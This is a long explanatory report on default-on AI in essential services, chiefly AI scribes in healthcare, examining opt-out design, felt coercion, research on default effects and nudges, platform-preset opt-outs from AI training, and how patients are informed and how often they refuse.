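# Default-on AI in essential services: opt-outs, felt coercion and public trust

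## What default-on AI is and how an opt-out works

Default-on AI is artificial intelligence that handles a person's case or contact unless that person acts to stop it. Hospitals, public agencies, banks and employers increasingly use it in essential services, which are those people cannot reasonably go without: healthcare, government services, banking and access to jobs. People can often refuse it through an opt-out, an arrangement in which the organisation uses AI unless the person says no. Some opt-outs are much more useful than others.

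Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, discuss an invented teaching case. A patient, XY, fills in forms before seeing a new physician, Dr M. On one form, the hospital asks for consent to use an AI note-taker, or AI scribe, which records the conversation and drafts the clinical note. XY declines because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. The hospital promises on the form that refusing will not interfere with care. On the day of the visit, the medical assistant remarks that most patients consent and cannot explain how the visit will go without the tool. Dr M, who now relies on the tool for documentation, asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY hesitates, then gives in. When Dr M later invites questions, XY asks none.

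This hospital's official policy is opt-in, meaning it uses AI only if the person agrees first. But in the consulting room, staff treated the AI note-taker as standard and left XY to argue against it, which is how an opt-out works. The default effect is the increase in the share of people who end up with an option because it is preset, and it can be large. Opt-out uptake is the share of affected people who use an opt-out, and here XY would count as a patient who consented.

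The opt-out cost is the time, effort, knowledge, delay or risk it takes to refuse the AI. For XY it was mostly risk, since a patient in that position may fear that the doctor will think them difficult. The human alternative is the same service delivered by a person to someone who refuses the AI. In this case it would have been a visit at which Dr M wrote the notes, which nobody offered XY.

Felt coercion is a person's sense of having had no real choice, regardless of the formal rules. The American Association for Physician Leadership has published a physician's account of a real visit similar to XY's, in which a new patient hesitated over the AI scribe, agreed to it, and filed a complaint within days. Reactance, a related term from psychology, is the urge to resist that people feel when a freedom seems threatened. Legitimacy can mean that an institution is entitled to impose an arrangement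 (the normative sense) or that people accept that it is (the empirical sense), and a hospital could have either without the other.

### Four roles, four kinds of refusal

An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician. Refusing it is comparatively simple because the clinician still provides the care and only the note-taking changes. KFF Health News advises patients that they can ask for a pause at any point, and that if they decline altogether, the clinician will probably go back to typing. Patients do have to refuse before the sensitive part of the conversation to keep it from being recorded.

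Other default-on systems answer phone calls. The US Social Security Administration reports that automated call routing and voice recognition handled 40 percent of calls to its national phone line in fiscal year 2026 (Newsroom America, *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). A caller who refuses such a system gets an answer only if a person picks up. Automation may make that person easier to reach. The agency reports that the average wait fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes. The 40 percent figure doesn't show how many callers had wanted a human.

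It is less clear what patients can refuse when AI makes recommendations. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, contrast two tools. Patients can decline to use a chatbot that screens them for depression before a therapy appointment. But neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of an automated warning in the hospital's record system that flags patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Michelle Mello and colleagues observe, in a paper excerpted in Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), that clinicians do not usually discuss decision-support tools with patients. Patients may therefore not know there is anything to refuse.

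In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) examine what patients are asking for when they refuse the use of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in their treatment. They separate a request to keep AI away from one's data and decisions from a request that the hospital provide another way of working. They argue that the first can carry substantial weight, especially where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake. The second, which demands extra staff time and infrastructure, is harder to justify, and they see no unlimited duty to maintain a parallel service without AI. They compare the situation to surgery in which a trainee takes part, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing who participates but cannot dictate every aid a doctor uses. This is an ethical argument, and the paper calls for studies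 of how many patients want to decline and why.

When AI makes a decision on its own, there may be no human judgement to rely on instead. Mello and colleagues call autonomous AI rare in healthcare. More natural examples are lending software that rejects an application and hiring software that discards one before anyone reads it. Refusing AI in these cases means insisting that a person make the decision. Applicants may learn about the software only from the result, so a refusal can easily become an appeal.

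Products also change function, so a patient who agreed to a tool that records consultations could end up with one that also gives medical advice. Australia's medical-device regulator found that some AI scribes propose diagnoses or treatments, which may breach the law, according to Information Age's *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere*. In the same article, Saeed Akhlaghpour, an information-systems researcher at the University of Queensland, warned about scribes that gain new features without fresh consent from users.

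### From mandate to opt-in

The range starts with the mandate, under which an organisation uses AI and nobody can refuse it. A US rule in force since 26 December 2025 authorises Customs and Border Protection to require facial images from all non-citizens leaving the country, as Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) reports. US citizens can opt out of the same system by asking for manual inspection, although most airlines and ports will keep offering face matching as the default, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*.

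Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital network, uses an opt-out system. It records patients' conversations with nurses, including in emergency rooms, and processes them with AI unless the patient objects, according to 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits*. Penn Medicine uses the same kind of tool but requires patients to opt in. It tells patients on its *Ambient documentation FAQs* page that clinicians record only with their consent and can stop at any time.

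Active choice falls between an opt-out and an opt-in. It has no default, so the person must pick an option. *How doctors use AI scribes to draft up clinical notes*, by the medical columnist Roach (2026), includes a reader's letter about a check-in kiosk where patients could not finish signing in without accepting the AI tool, though an on-screen message invited them to raise objections with the doctor. The kiosk would have offered an active choice if it had also had a button for declining and neither button had been preselected. If a person does nothing, the AI runs under an opt-out and stays off under an opt-in, while under an active choice the process pauses until they choose.

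### The parts of an opt-out

Every opt-out has a notice that AI is in use, a way to refuse, the burden of refusing, a human alternative, and a consequence for the person who refuses. If any one of these fails in practice, people may not have a usable choice, even if the organisation has provided for all of them on paper.

Notice can fail simply because people don't register it. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults with an American Medical Association survey of physicians. Among the public, 16 percent reported that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46 percent did not know. Among physicians, 81 percent used AI in their practices. The comparison is rough because the physician survey covered 17 kinds of use, some of which may never involve a given patient, and the 81 percent includes 9 percent who were unsure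 which uses their practice had adopted. Even so, many patients may have encountered AI without knowing it.

When and how patients are told also matters. Patients surveyed by UC Davis Health (2025) wanted to hear about a digital note-taker early, when booking, arriving or checking in, and 57 percent preferred to be told face to face. Doctors Manitoba's *AI Scribe Poster for Primary Care Clinics* informs waiting patients of their right to decline. But CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), written for California physicians, rates passive signs as insufficient and calls for explicit consent plus an opt-out.

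Even a timely notice can tell patients very little. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, must obtain consent before they record a session with its AI scribe. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several of them said the consent process did not explain where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them, or who has access, partly because Kaiser had not told them. A Kaiser technology executive has said that the organisation introduced the tool after careful review and testing.

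An opt-out can also be missing from the place where people need it. Alex Rosenblat, a privacy researcher, booked an online appointment with a Virginia clinic in October 2025 and described the check-in in The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026). The clinic's privacy notice said patients could refuse by using a form, but didn't link to it. The only button was "I accept", and skipping it produced an error message. Rosenblat emailed the address in the notice and got a promise the next day that the company handling consent would block the sharing. Rosenblat then clicked "I accept" anyway, but typed a refusal into the box meant for a name. The dispute was about sharing medical records, not AI, but a clinic could set up an AI opt-out the same way.

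Rosenblat was doing research and had the patience for the process. Rosenblat (2026) reported in October that a later attempt at a major hospital was even harder, because opting out of record sharing involved a notary and staff who gave wrong information. Many patients, including a lawyer who works on privacy, told The Markup that they feared providers would see them as inconvenient if they pushed back. Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out that courts in other areas of privacy law have declined to recognise an opt-out right where using it is possible but unduly onerous.

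A human alternative requires staff with time to provide it. Roach's correspondent complained, in a single anonymous letter, that doctors got angry when patients asked them not to use AI and then used it anyway, as the visit reports showed. A clearer account of the workload behind such refusals comes from Kaiser, where a social worker and union steward told The Markup that managers often recommend the AI scribe to clinicians who have fallen behind on documentation. If an employer sets caseloads on the assumption that software writes the notes, clinicians who agree to write them by hand have no time scheduled for it.

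Kobi Leins, an Australian AI expert, had professionally reviewed the AI scribe that a specialist wanted to use at her child's appointment, and she had no difficulty refusing it. The practice replied that the specialist could not perform timely assessments without AI transcription and that Leins was welcome to look elsewhere. It cancelled the appointment and refunded her deposit. According to Information Age, Australian providers may turn patients away for any reason except in emergencies, provided they help the patient's care continue in some way. In the consent script published by the University of Calgary, the clinician promises that care will not change if the patient declines.

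That promise may be too strong. Temsah and colleagues want clinicians to warn patients about the real effects of refusing, such as a slower review of their case, but insist that refusal must not deprive patients of otherwise appropriate care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, similarly rules out unjustified delay or inferior care for patients who refuse. The hard cases will be delays that an organisation caused by cutting the staff who used to do the work.

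### Consumer software, and the difficulty of leaving

The fullest catalogue of default-on designs comes from ordinary software. For *Imposing AI* (2025), Beignon, Thibault and Maudet spent four months from September 2024 collecting 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps. They found examples on their own devices and through word of mouth, social media and open calls, and included only features labelled as AI in products that had previously worked without generative AI. They grouped the examples by tactic and matched them to an existing classification of deceptive design patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make.

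They found two broad strategies. One promotes AI features at the expense of the rest of the product. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to users' activities, and users could not turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could turn this off for one video at a time but, as far as the researchers could tell, not altogether. In the note-taking program Notion, each new database came with an AI summary field, which users could "ignore" but, unlike other fields, not delete. In other products, the only way to decline was some version of "maybe later". The other strategy uses imagery, such as sparkle icons and helpful "assistants", that makes AI look effortless and hides its weaknesses.

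Beignon and colleagues describe their sample as unrepresentative and give no counts, so the study cannot show how common any tactic is. They did not examine companies' intentions or ask users how they reacted, and their main worry is the environmental cost of AI. They also concede that "deceptive" fits imperfectly, because users generally know they are looking at AI. They are troubled by the companies' power over people who depend on a product and cannot easily move their files or contacts. Opt-outs from data sharing have similar defects. Gizmodo's *The Dark Patterns Keeping You From Opting Out of Data Sharing* says that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, examined 38 large companies, including AI firms, and reported designs that frustrate and confuse people who try to opt out.

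Still, someone fed up with Strava can run without it. Leaving an essential service is much harder, and for some people close to impossible. Gerke and Simon point out that XY may have no access to another doctor because of a narrow insurance network or a lack of transport. People claiming Social Security can't switch to another agency. Spector-Bagdady and London use the phrase "front-door consent" for the forms patients sign on arrival, which they must accept or go without care at that clinic. A bad default in consumer software mostly wastes people's time and irritates them, and the maker risks losing customers over it. A hospital or benefits office that sets the same default faces much less of that pressure, and the people it serves may have to choose between accepting the AI and going without the service.

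## Why people keep the default, and how large the effect is

A hospital that runs an AI note-taker unless patients object will probably record more of them than a hospital that asks everyone first. Some of the extra patients don't mind being recorded, and others would have refused if asked. The size of each group depends on why people keep the default. Researchers usually give four reasons: effort, inattention, treating the default as advice, and loss aversion.

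### Why people stay put

Effort is the most obvious reason people keep the default. A patient who wants to refuse may have to find a form, phone an office or argue with a receptionist, while a patient who accepts does nothing. The work can also be mental. In a 2003 study of organ donation, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein noted that many people avoid deciding because the subject is unpleasant and stressful. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the default still had a large effect in their online experiment, where people could change it with one mouse click.

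People who don't notice they have a choice never weigh the effort of opting out. Hurry may matter too. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, linked stronger default effects to shorter decision times. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, timed 600 people over two default choices and found no significant difference between quick and slow responders. These results need not conflict, since someone in a rush may behave differently from someone who simply answers fast. Neither study covers patients who never see the notice, because the researchers showed every participant the choice.

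People may also take a default as a recommendation. If a clinic turns the AI on by default, a patient may assume that the clinic has checked it and recommends it. XY, the patient in Gerke and Simon's invented case, heard something similar from the medical assistant. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, a review of research on organ donation, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) add that a default can change what refusing means. Where everyone is a donor unless they object, declining may seem a worse lapse than not signing up does in an opt-in system. Distrust can reverse the effect, because people may see the default as an imposition and push back. When the Netherlands switched to an opt-out system for organ donation, many citizens who had registered as donors changed their status to non-donor.

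Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A default sets the starting point, so whatever people would give up by leaving it feels like a loss. A patient might dwell on losing the doctor's undivided attention when a clinic's AI is on by default, but on losing privacy when it is off by default. According to Steffel and colleagues, people also think first of reasons for the preset option, so they give the alternative less consideration.

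Most real defaults probably work through several of these causes at once. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined three mechanisms across 58 datasets: endorsement (people take the default as advice), endowment (people see the default as the status quo) and ease. Defaults had more influence when they worked through endorsement or endowment, and the paper reported no such result for ease. This suggests that even if a hospital let patients refuse with a single click, the default could keep much of its influence.

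### Organ donors and pension savers

In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. Some learned that residents there were not organ donors by default, others learned that residents were, and both groups could confirm or change that status. A third group had no default and had to choose. The share who agreed to be donors was 42 percent under the opt-in, 82 percent under the opt-out, and 79 percent among those who had to choose.

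The active-choice result shows roughly what people want when asked outright. The opt-out result was close to it, so in this experiment the opt-in led people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. This may or may not hold for AI in a clinic. Testing it would require the same comparison, including a group of patients who have to pick yes or no.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared consent rates for organ donation in European countries. In four opt-in countries, the rate ranged from 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In seven opt-out countries, it ranged from 86 percent in Sweden to 99.98 percent in Austria. A Dutch campaign sent more than 12 million letters, in a country of 15.8 million people, asking citizens to register, but the consent rate did not change. The gap between opt-in and opt-out countries was larger than the gap in the experiment, and Johnson and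 Goldstein attributed the difference partly to the forms, phone calls and letters required to change one's status.

The national percentages, however, measure different things. In the opt-in countries, the researchers counted people who had said yes, while in the opt-out countries they counted everyone who had not said no, which could include people who had never thought about it.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a US company that had begun to enrol new employees automatically in its retirement savings plan, leaving them free to withdraw. According to a summary by Jachimowicz and colleagues, employees were 50 percent more likely to take part under automatic enrolment than when they had to sign up. Many also kept the company's preset contribution rate and investment, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. In later work by Madrian and three co-authors, 65 to 87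 percent of new participants saved at the default rate. Agreement with the default is unlikely to explain this, because a single rate would hardly have suited so many employees with different incomes, ages and plans.

### Registered consent and donated organs

A default can change what people agree to without much changing what they do. In one experiment in the review by Steffel and colleagues, researchers invited 4,005 British adults to visit the official donor registration site. When participants had to untick a box to decline the visit, 53 percent more of them agreed to go than when they had to tick a box to accept. But fewer than 1 percent of all participants completed their registration.

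Johnson and Goldstein estimated that countries with opt-out organ donation had 16 percent more deceased donors, 16.4 per million people against 14.1, after allowing for differences in education, religion and transplant facilities. A review by Steffel and colleagues listed 21 studies that found higher consent, donation or transplantation under an opt-out, one that found a decrease, and four that found no clear difference, one of which is also among the 21. However, many of these studies compared different countries, which may also differ in their hospitals, road deaths or attitudes to donation, and some had no statistical controls.

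Studies that follow the same country before and after a change of law avoid much of that problem. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tracked Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of deceased donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. The switch to an opt-out brought no detectable increase, with an estimated effect of a 1.7 percent fall and a range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. The sample is small because only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified had usable records from both before and after a real change in practice.

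Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, a change that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely, with clear gains in Wales and Argentina and a clear fall in England, which switched during the COVID-19 pandemic. Donations by living people, which the laws did not cover, fell by 29 percent. In follow-up surveys and experiments, the researchers traced this fall to a belief that the opt-out had already solved the shortage.

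Presumed consent does not always lead to organ donation, because doctors still ask relatives, who may not know whether the dead person wanted to donate or merely never objected. After Chile switched to an opt-out system in 2010, deceased donation fell by 29 percent and more families refused. AI opt-outs mostly lack this step. If a patient does not object to an AI scribe, recording starts and no one else checks whether the patient agreed. A default may therefore affect the use of AI more directly than it affects the supply of organs.

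### The dispute over the average

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled every study they could find that compared an opt-in with an opt-out, with 73,675 participants in all. Across the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out raised the share who ended up with the preset option by an average of 27 percentage points. Over all 58 datasets, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, where researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showing no significant effect, and two showing the opposite effect. Defaults had larger effects than average in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices.

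This average could be too high, because researchers and journals tend to prefer striking results and trials in which a default did nothing may go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated their result. They estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and that adding them would have raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as widely as these do.

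A much larger and more sharply disputed meta-analysis, by Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch (2022), pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies of nudges. Nudges are changes to how choices are presented that leave every option open, such as defaults, reminders and clearer labels. The meta-analysis reported an average effect of 0.43 and moderate publication bias. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, reanalysed the data and found that the smallest effects were missing, probably because unimpressive results had gone unpublished.

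Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between an effect and none. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure for this group was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. The letter's title therefore fits information and reminders better than defaults. Maier and colleagues also stressed that some nudges might work even where the average is close to zero.

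*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), another reply to Mertens and her co-authors, disputed the idea that nudges work in general. Daniel Goldstein, whose organ-donation study did much to make defaults popular, was a co-author.

Government trials offer a check on published studies because researchers can count all of them, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small studies, and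 most of the rest to differences in the kind of nudge. These figures cover all kinds of nudge, so 1.4 points is not an estimate for defaults.

Direct replications have also had mixed results. Peng and colleagues, including Eric Johnson, gave 600 people two choices with randomly assigned defaults. Significantly more people chose a green energy supplier when it was the default. The organ donation question reused the exact 2003 wording, but the default made no significant difference, with 61 percent agreeing to be donors under the opt-out and 59 percent across both groups. The study's main purpose was to compare people with AI simulations of them, and the simulations showed the reverse pattern, with a strong default effect for organ donation and no significant one for energy. More people may have made up their minds about donation since 2003, but the experiment cannot show that.

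An organisation that presets AI in an essential service should not count on a 27-point gain, nor assume that the gain will be trivial. Defaults look stronger than most nudges, but a pooled average is a poor guide to the effect in a particular clinic, which would have to measure its own default against an active choice.

### The cost of finding out

In *Rethinking Nudge* (2020), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that the effort of becoming informed usually matters more than the effort of switching, which most accounts of defaults emphasize. They distinguish the mechanical cost, which is the effort of changing a setting, from the information cost, which is the effort of learning what the default does, what the alternative is, and which is better. An employee can change a pension contribution by ticking a box, but choosing the right rate means projecting a lifetime's income and spending.

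A fully informed person would leave the default whenever the alternative was better by more than the mechanical cost. Few people are fully informed, and for many it isn't worth the trouble to become so. They can still act on a hunch about which option suits them, and will leave if it favours the alternative strongly enough to cover the mechanical cost. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call leaving on a hunch uninformed opt-out. It contradicts a common view, which they quote from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that lack of information helps explain why people keep defaults. In their theory, high mechanical costs make a default "sticky". High information costs combined with low mechanical costs can make it "slippery", so that people abandon it without knowing much about it.

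Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point to pension saving, the standard example of a default that people tend to keep. When the default was to save nothing, about 60 percent of employees opted out. Under automatic enrolment at 3 percent of pay, a similar share opted out of that rate, many of them with little idea of what they needed. The 65 to 87 percent who saved at the default rate in Madrian's later work were new participants, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar note that people gradually leave defaults. They also cite an experiment with employees in Afghanistan, in which many more people left the default contribution rate after a financial consultation.

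The theory fits AI opt-outs well. Saying "please don't record me" takes a second, but learning where the recording goes, who can hear it and how often the software makes mistakes could take hours. Sometimes the clinician does not know either, as with the Kaiser therapists. Patients in that position are likely to decide by their general feelings about AI, so the number of refusals a clinic sees may not reflect an informed judgement of its tool. Making it easier to opt out would let more people act on those feelings, but it would not make their decisions better informed.

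### What a low opt-out rate can show

Low opt-out rates do not prove on their own that people agree to AI being used by default, though organisations that use it this way may be tempted to cite them as proof. An invented example shows why the rates are not enough.

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients and records their appointments with AI unless they opt out. Of these patients, 300 would rather refuse. The notice is on a poster and in a long form, and 40 percent of the 300, or 120 patients, see it. Half of those think refusing is worth the effort and the risk of annoying the doctor, so 60 patients opt out and the hospital reports an opt-out rate of 6 percent. At hospital B, only 60 of 1,000 patients would rather refuse. All of them see the notice and opt out, so hospital B also reports 6 percent.

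| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would rather refuse | 300 | 60 |
| Also notice the opt-out | 120 | 60 |
| Also think refusing is worth it | 60 | 60 |
| Opt-out uptake | 6% | 6% |
| Recorded although they would rather refuse | 240 | 0 |

Opt-out uptake is the share of patients who object, multiplied by the share of objectors who notice and the share of those who think it worth acting. At hospital A this is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06, and at hospital B it is 0.06 × 1 × 1 = 0.06. Each hospital observes only the result, which many other combinations could produce. If 90 percent of patients objected but only one in fifteen of them refused, uptake would still be 6 percent.

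The example assumes that everyone who opts out really objects. If so, the number of people who opt out is the minimum number of objectors, but it doesn't set a maximum. Even that minimum is less reliable when people opt out on a hunch, since some of them might have accepted the tool if they had understood it.

The measured size of a default effect can depend on how researchers count people who don't make a choice. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,069 Dutch adults could answer "I don't know" when asked about organ donation. Counting those answers as acceptance of the default made consent 64 percent higher under the opt-out than under the opt-in. Leaving them out cut the difference to 24 percent.

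According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on emotion and self-regulation, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. If that holds for AI defaults, many of the patients who say nothing may be content. But the finding is about nudges in general, and a hospital cannot use it to identify which patients kept quiet because they agreed.

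A hospital could find out by changing one of the steps. Suppose a nurse tells every patient about the recording and the right to refuse. If half of the objectors at hospital A still think refusing is worth it, 150 patients opt out and the opt-out rate rises to 15 percent. At hospital B it stays at 6 percent, because every objector had already refused. The hospital could also ask a sample of the patients who did not opt out whether they would rather not be recorded. At hospital A, about a quarter of the 940 would say yes.

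### Refusals that platforms preset

A high rate of refusal may also come from a default, as with website opt-outs from AI training. EU copyright law lets AI developers copy publicly accessible web pages for training unless the rights holder objects in a machine-readable form. Site owners usually object by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect. The law treats such a line as the rights holder's decision. Marcin Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, checked who writes these lines.

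*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Companies that build or host the sites had preset between 15 and 78 percent of those opt-outs. The Czech rate was highest mainly because Shoptet, an online-shop platform, sets its shops to refuse AI training unless the owner changes the setting. Without the largest single source of opt-outs, the Czech rate would have been 0.84 percent.

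On platforms that opted sites out of AI training by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites were opted out, compared with at most 2.1 percent on platforms where owners had to choose the setting themselves. These figures come from real settings, not a survey, but owners were not randomly assigned to platforms, and a small shop may care less about AI training than a newspaper does. The national lists also overstate the influence of platforms because they came from a web archive that leaves out sites that block its crawler, and many of those sites had opted out. Platform defaults produced 30 percent of opt-outs in a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, compared with 71 percent on the Slovak list.

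Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", meaning a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. This default protects people who might never have acted, whereas a hospital's default exposes patients to recording, as preselected options on cookie notices often expose visitors to tracking. In each case, someone else has made the choice. It is still an open legal question whether a preset refusal counts as the owner's own decision, and Lawenda suggests surveying shop owners to learn whether they know the setting exists.

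## Healthcare: AI note-takers and what patients are told

Doctors have taken up AI scribes faster than almost any other tool made for them in recent memory, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026). A clinician normally has to start the recording with the patient in the room, so patients have a better chance to refuse a scribe than most other medical AI. Evidence conflicts on how many refuse. Fewer than one in 200 patients reportedly did at Kaiser Permanente, but in a survey of patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, almost half declined once they had more detail about the tool.

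### From recording to signed note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians used an AI scribe in one pilot. The clinician opened the visit in a phone app linked to the electronic health record, confirmed that the patient and anyone else present agreed to be recorded, and pressed a button to record the whole conversation. When the clinician stopped the recording, the software drafted all or part of a note, such as the history, examination, assessment and plan, usually in less than a minute.

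An AI scribe uses a speech-recognition program to turn the audio into text and a large language model to rewrite the text as a structured note. The clinician corrects the draft and adds it to the record. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used scribes, and watched five of them at work. Ten of the 17 said the scribe helped them listen and engage with patients, and all of them described the burden of fixing errors.

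An AI scribe can only work from what people say aloud. One Toronto doctor talked with a patient who had metastatic cancer about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, and the cancer did not appear in the note. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it as the main diagnosis. Doctors also add things after the patient has left. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later wrote down that it was fixed to the chest and concerning.

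Patients therefore depend on the doctor to check the draft, and doctors vary in how much they change. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Of these users, 32 percent found errors often or always, and 14 percent rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all their drafts, while 16 percent corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Errors were most common when several people were in the room, the patient had a complex history, or the patient's first language was not English. Kaiser researchers reported a more reassuring result, with 35 of their tool's transcripts scoring an average of 48 out of 50.

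Organisations also treat the audio differently. Kaiser Permanente does not keep it, according to its Division of Research's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. A physician at NYU Langone recalled the product team saying that the data would be stored for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology, and was not comfortable with that.

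### How far scribes have spread

By 2026, 70 percent of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco, health system used AI scribes in their daily practice, Medical Economics reports. In Northern California, 7,260 Kaiser physicians used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024, according to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*. Physicians in mental health, emergency medicine and primary care were more likely than others to use one. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, studied a large academic health system that launched scribes across the entire organisation at once.

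Elsewhere scribes are less common. In the UK survey, 14 percent of GPs used them and another 39 percent intended to. Those shares may be too high, because the survey ran on a website for doctors and probably attracted more digitally engaged GPs. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, cites a study of 8,740 adult emergency visits at one academic centre where adoption was 11.2 percent.

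### A sign, a form or a question

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) reviewed public documents from healthcare organisations to see how they obtain consent for AI scribes. Most often, clinicians asked for spoken consent at the visit, and written forms were the second most common method. Companies that sell scribes mostly left consent to the hospital.

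Clinics and doctors vary widely in how they inform patients and whether they ask for consent. Stanford Health Care has an opt-out policy, under which clinicians must notify everyone in the room before recording and patients can decline. In the UK survey, 63 percent of GPs who used scribes said they routinely asked for consent. One who didn't ask compared the scribe to the Dictaphone doctors have long used for referral letters. The comparison is weak, because a dictating doctor records only their own voice. Another GP mentioned notices on consulting room doors and desks. Emergency departments have a harder problem, since some patients arrive confused or on a ventilator and cannot meaningfully consent.

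Time pressure pushes clinicians towards saying little. Of the 17 Toronto doctors, 15 described the demands of introducing the scribe and getting consent. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain it to a new patient. Patients also asked this doctor questions about data storage and access that the doctor didn't feel able to answer fully. At NYU Langone, one physician called consent plus an explanation "a waste of time" when every second of a visit counts.

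Advice to doctors tends to focus on reassuring patients. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, offers a sample consent form and tells doctors to explain what the AI does and doesn't do, reassure patients about privacy, show how the tool benefits them, and let them opt out. A doctor could follow all four suggestions without naming the company that processes the recording.

### Two refusal rates

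The Kaiser figure comes from a 2025 paper by Aaron Tierney and colleagues in the journal NEJM Catalyst. Lawrence and colleagues, who ran the NYU study, cite the paper for refusal rates below 0.5 percent where Kaiser had standard ways of notifying patients, such as signs or a spoken explanation. They refer to 2.5 million users, but Kaiser counted visits, and one patient can have many. Neither Kaiser's summary of the paper nor Feldheim's (2025) account for the American Medical Association (AMA), *AI scribes save 15,000 hours*, gives a refusal rate.

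Lawrence and colleagues report the rate but not the number of refusals, how Kaiser logged them, or how many patients clinicians asked. If the rate applies to all 2,576,627 visits, patients refused in fewer than 13,000. But that total includes only visits in which the physician used the scribe. If a patient refuses before the recording starts, the refusal is counted only if someone notes it, and busy clinicians may not.

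Kaiser's notices seem to have been fairly brief. During the 2023 pilot, according to the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, patients could read a one-page handout and posters, and clinicians obtained consent before using the scribe. This is formally an opt-in, so the 0.5 percent is the share of patients who declined when asked or informed, which is not quite the same as the share who opt out of a default-on system.

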